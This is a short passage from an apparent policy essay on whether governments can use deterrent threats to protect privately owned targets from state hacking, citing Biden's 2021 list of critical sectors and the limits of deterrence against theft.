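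But a government can also make such threats to protect private property. In June 2021 Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of 16 critical sectors that Russia should not attack, many of them largely privately owned. Deterrence also works better against sabotage than against theft, because a victim may never discover that someone has copied a file. And a declaration would show rivals where the most valuable work was, which could increase attacks. Forethought fears that a merger would also increase them.
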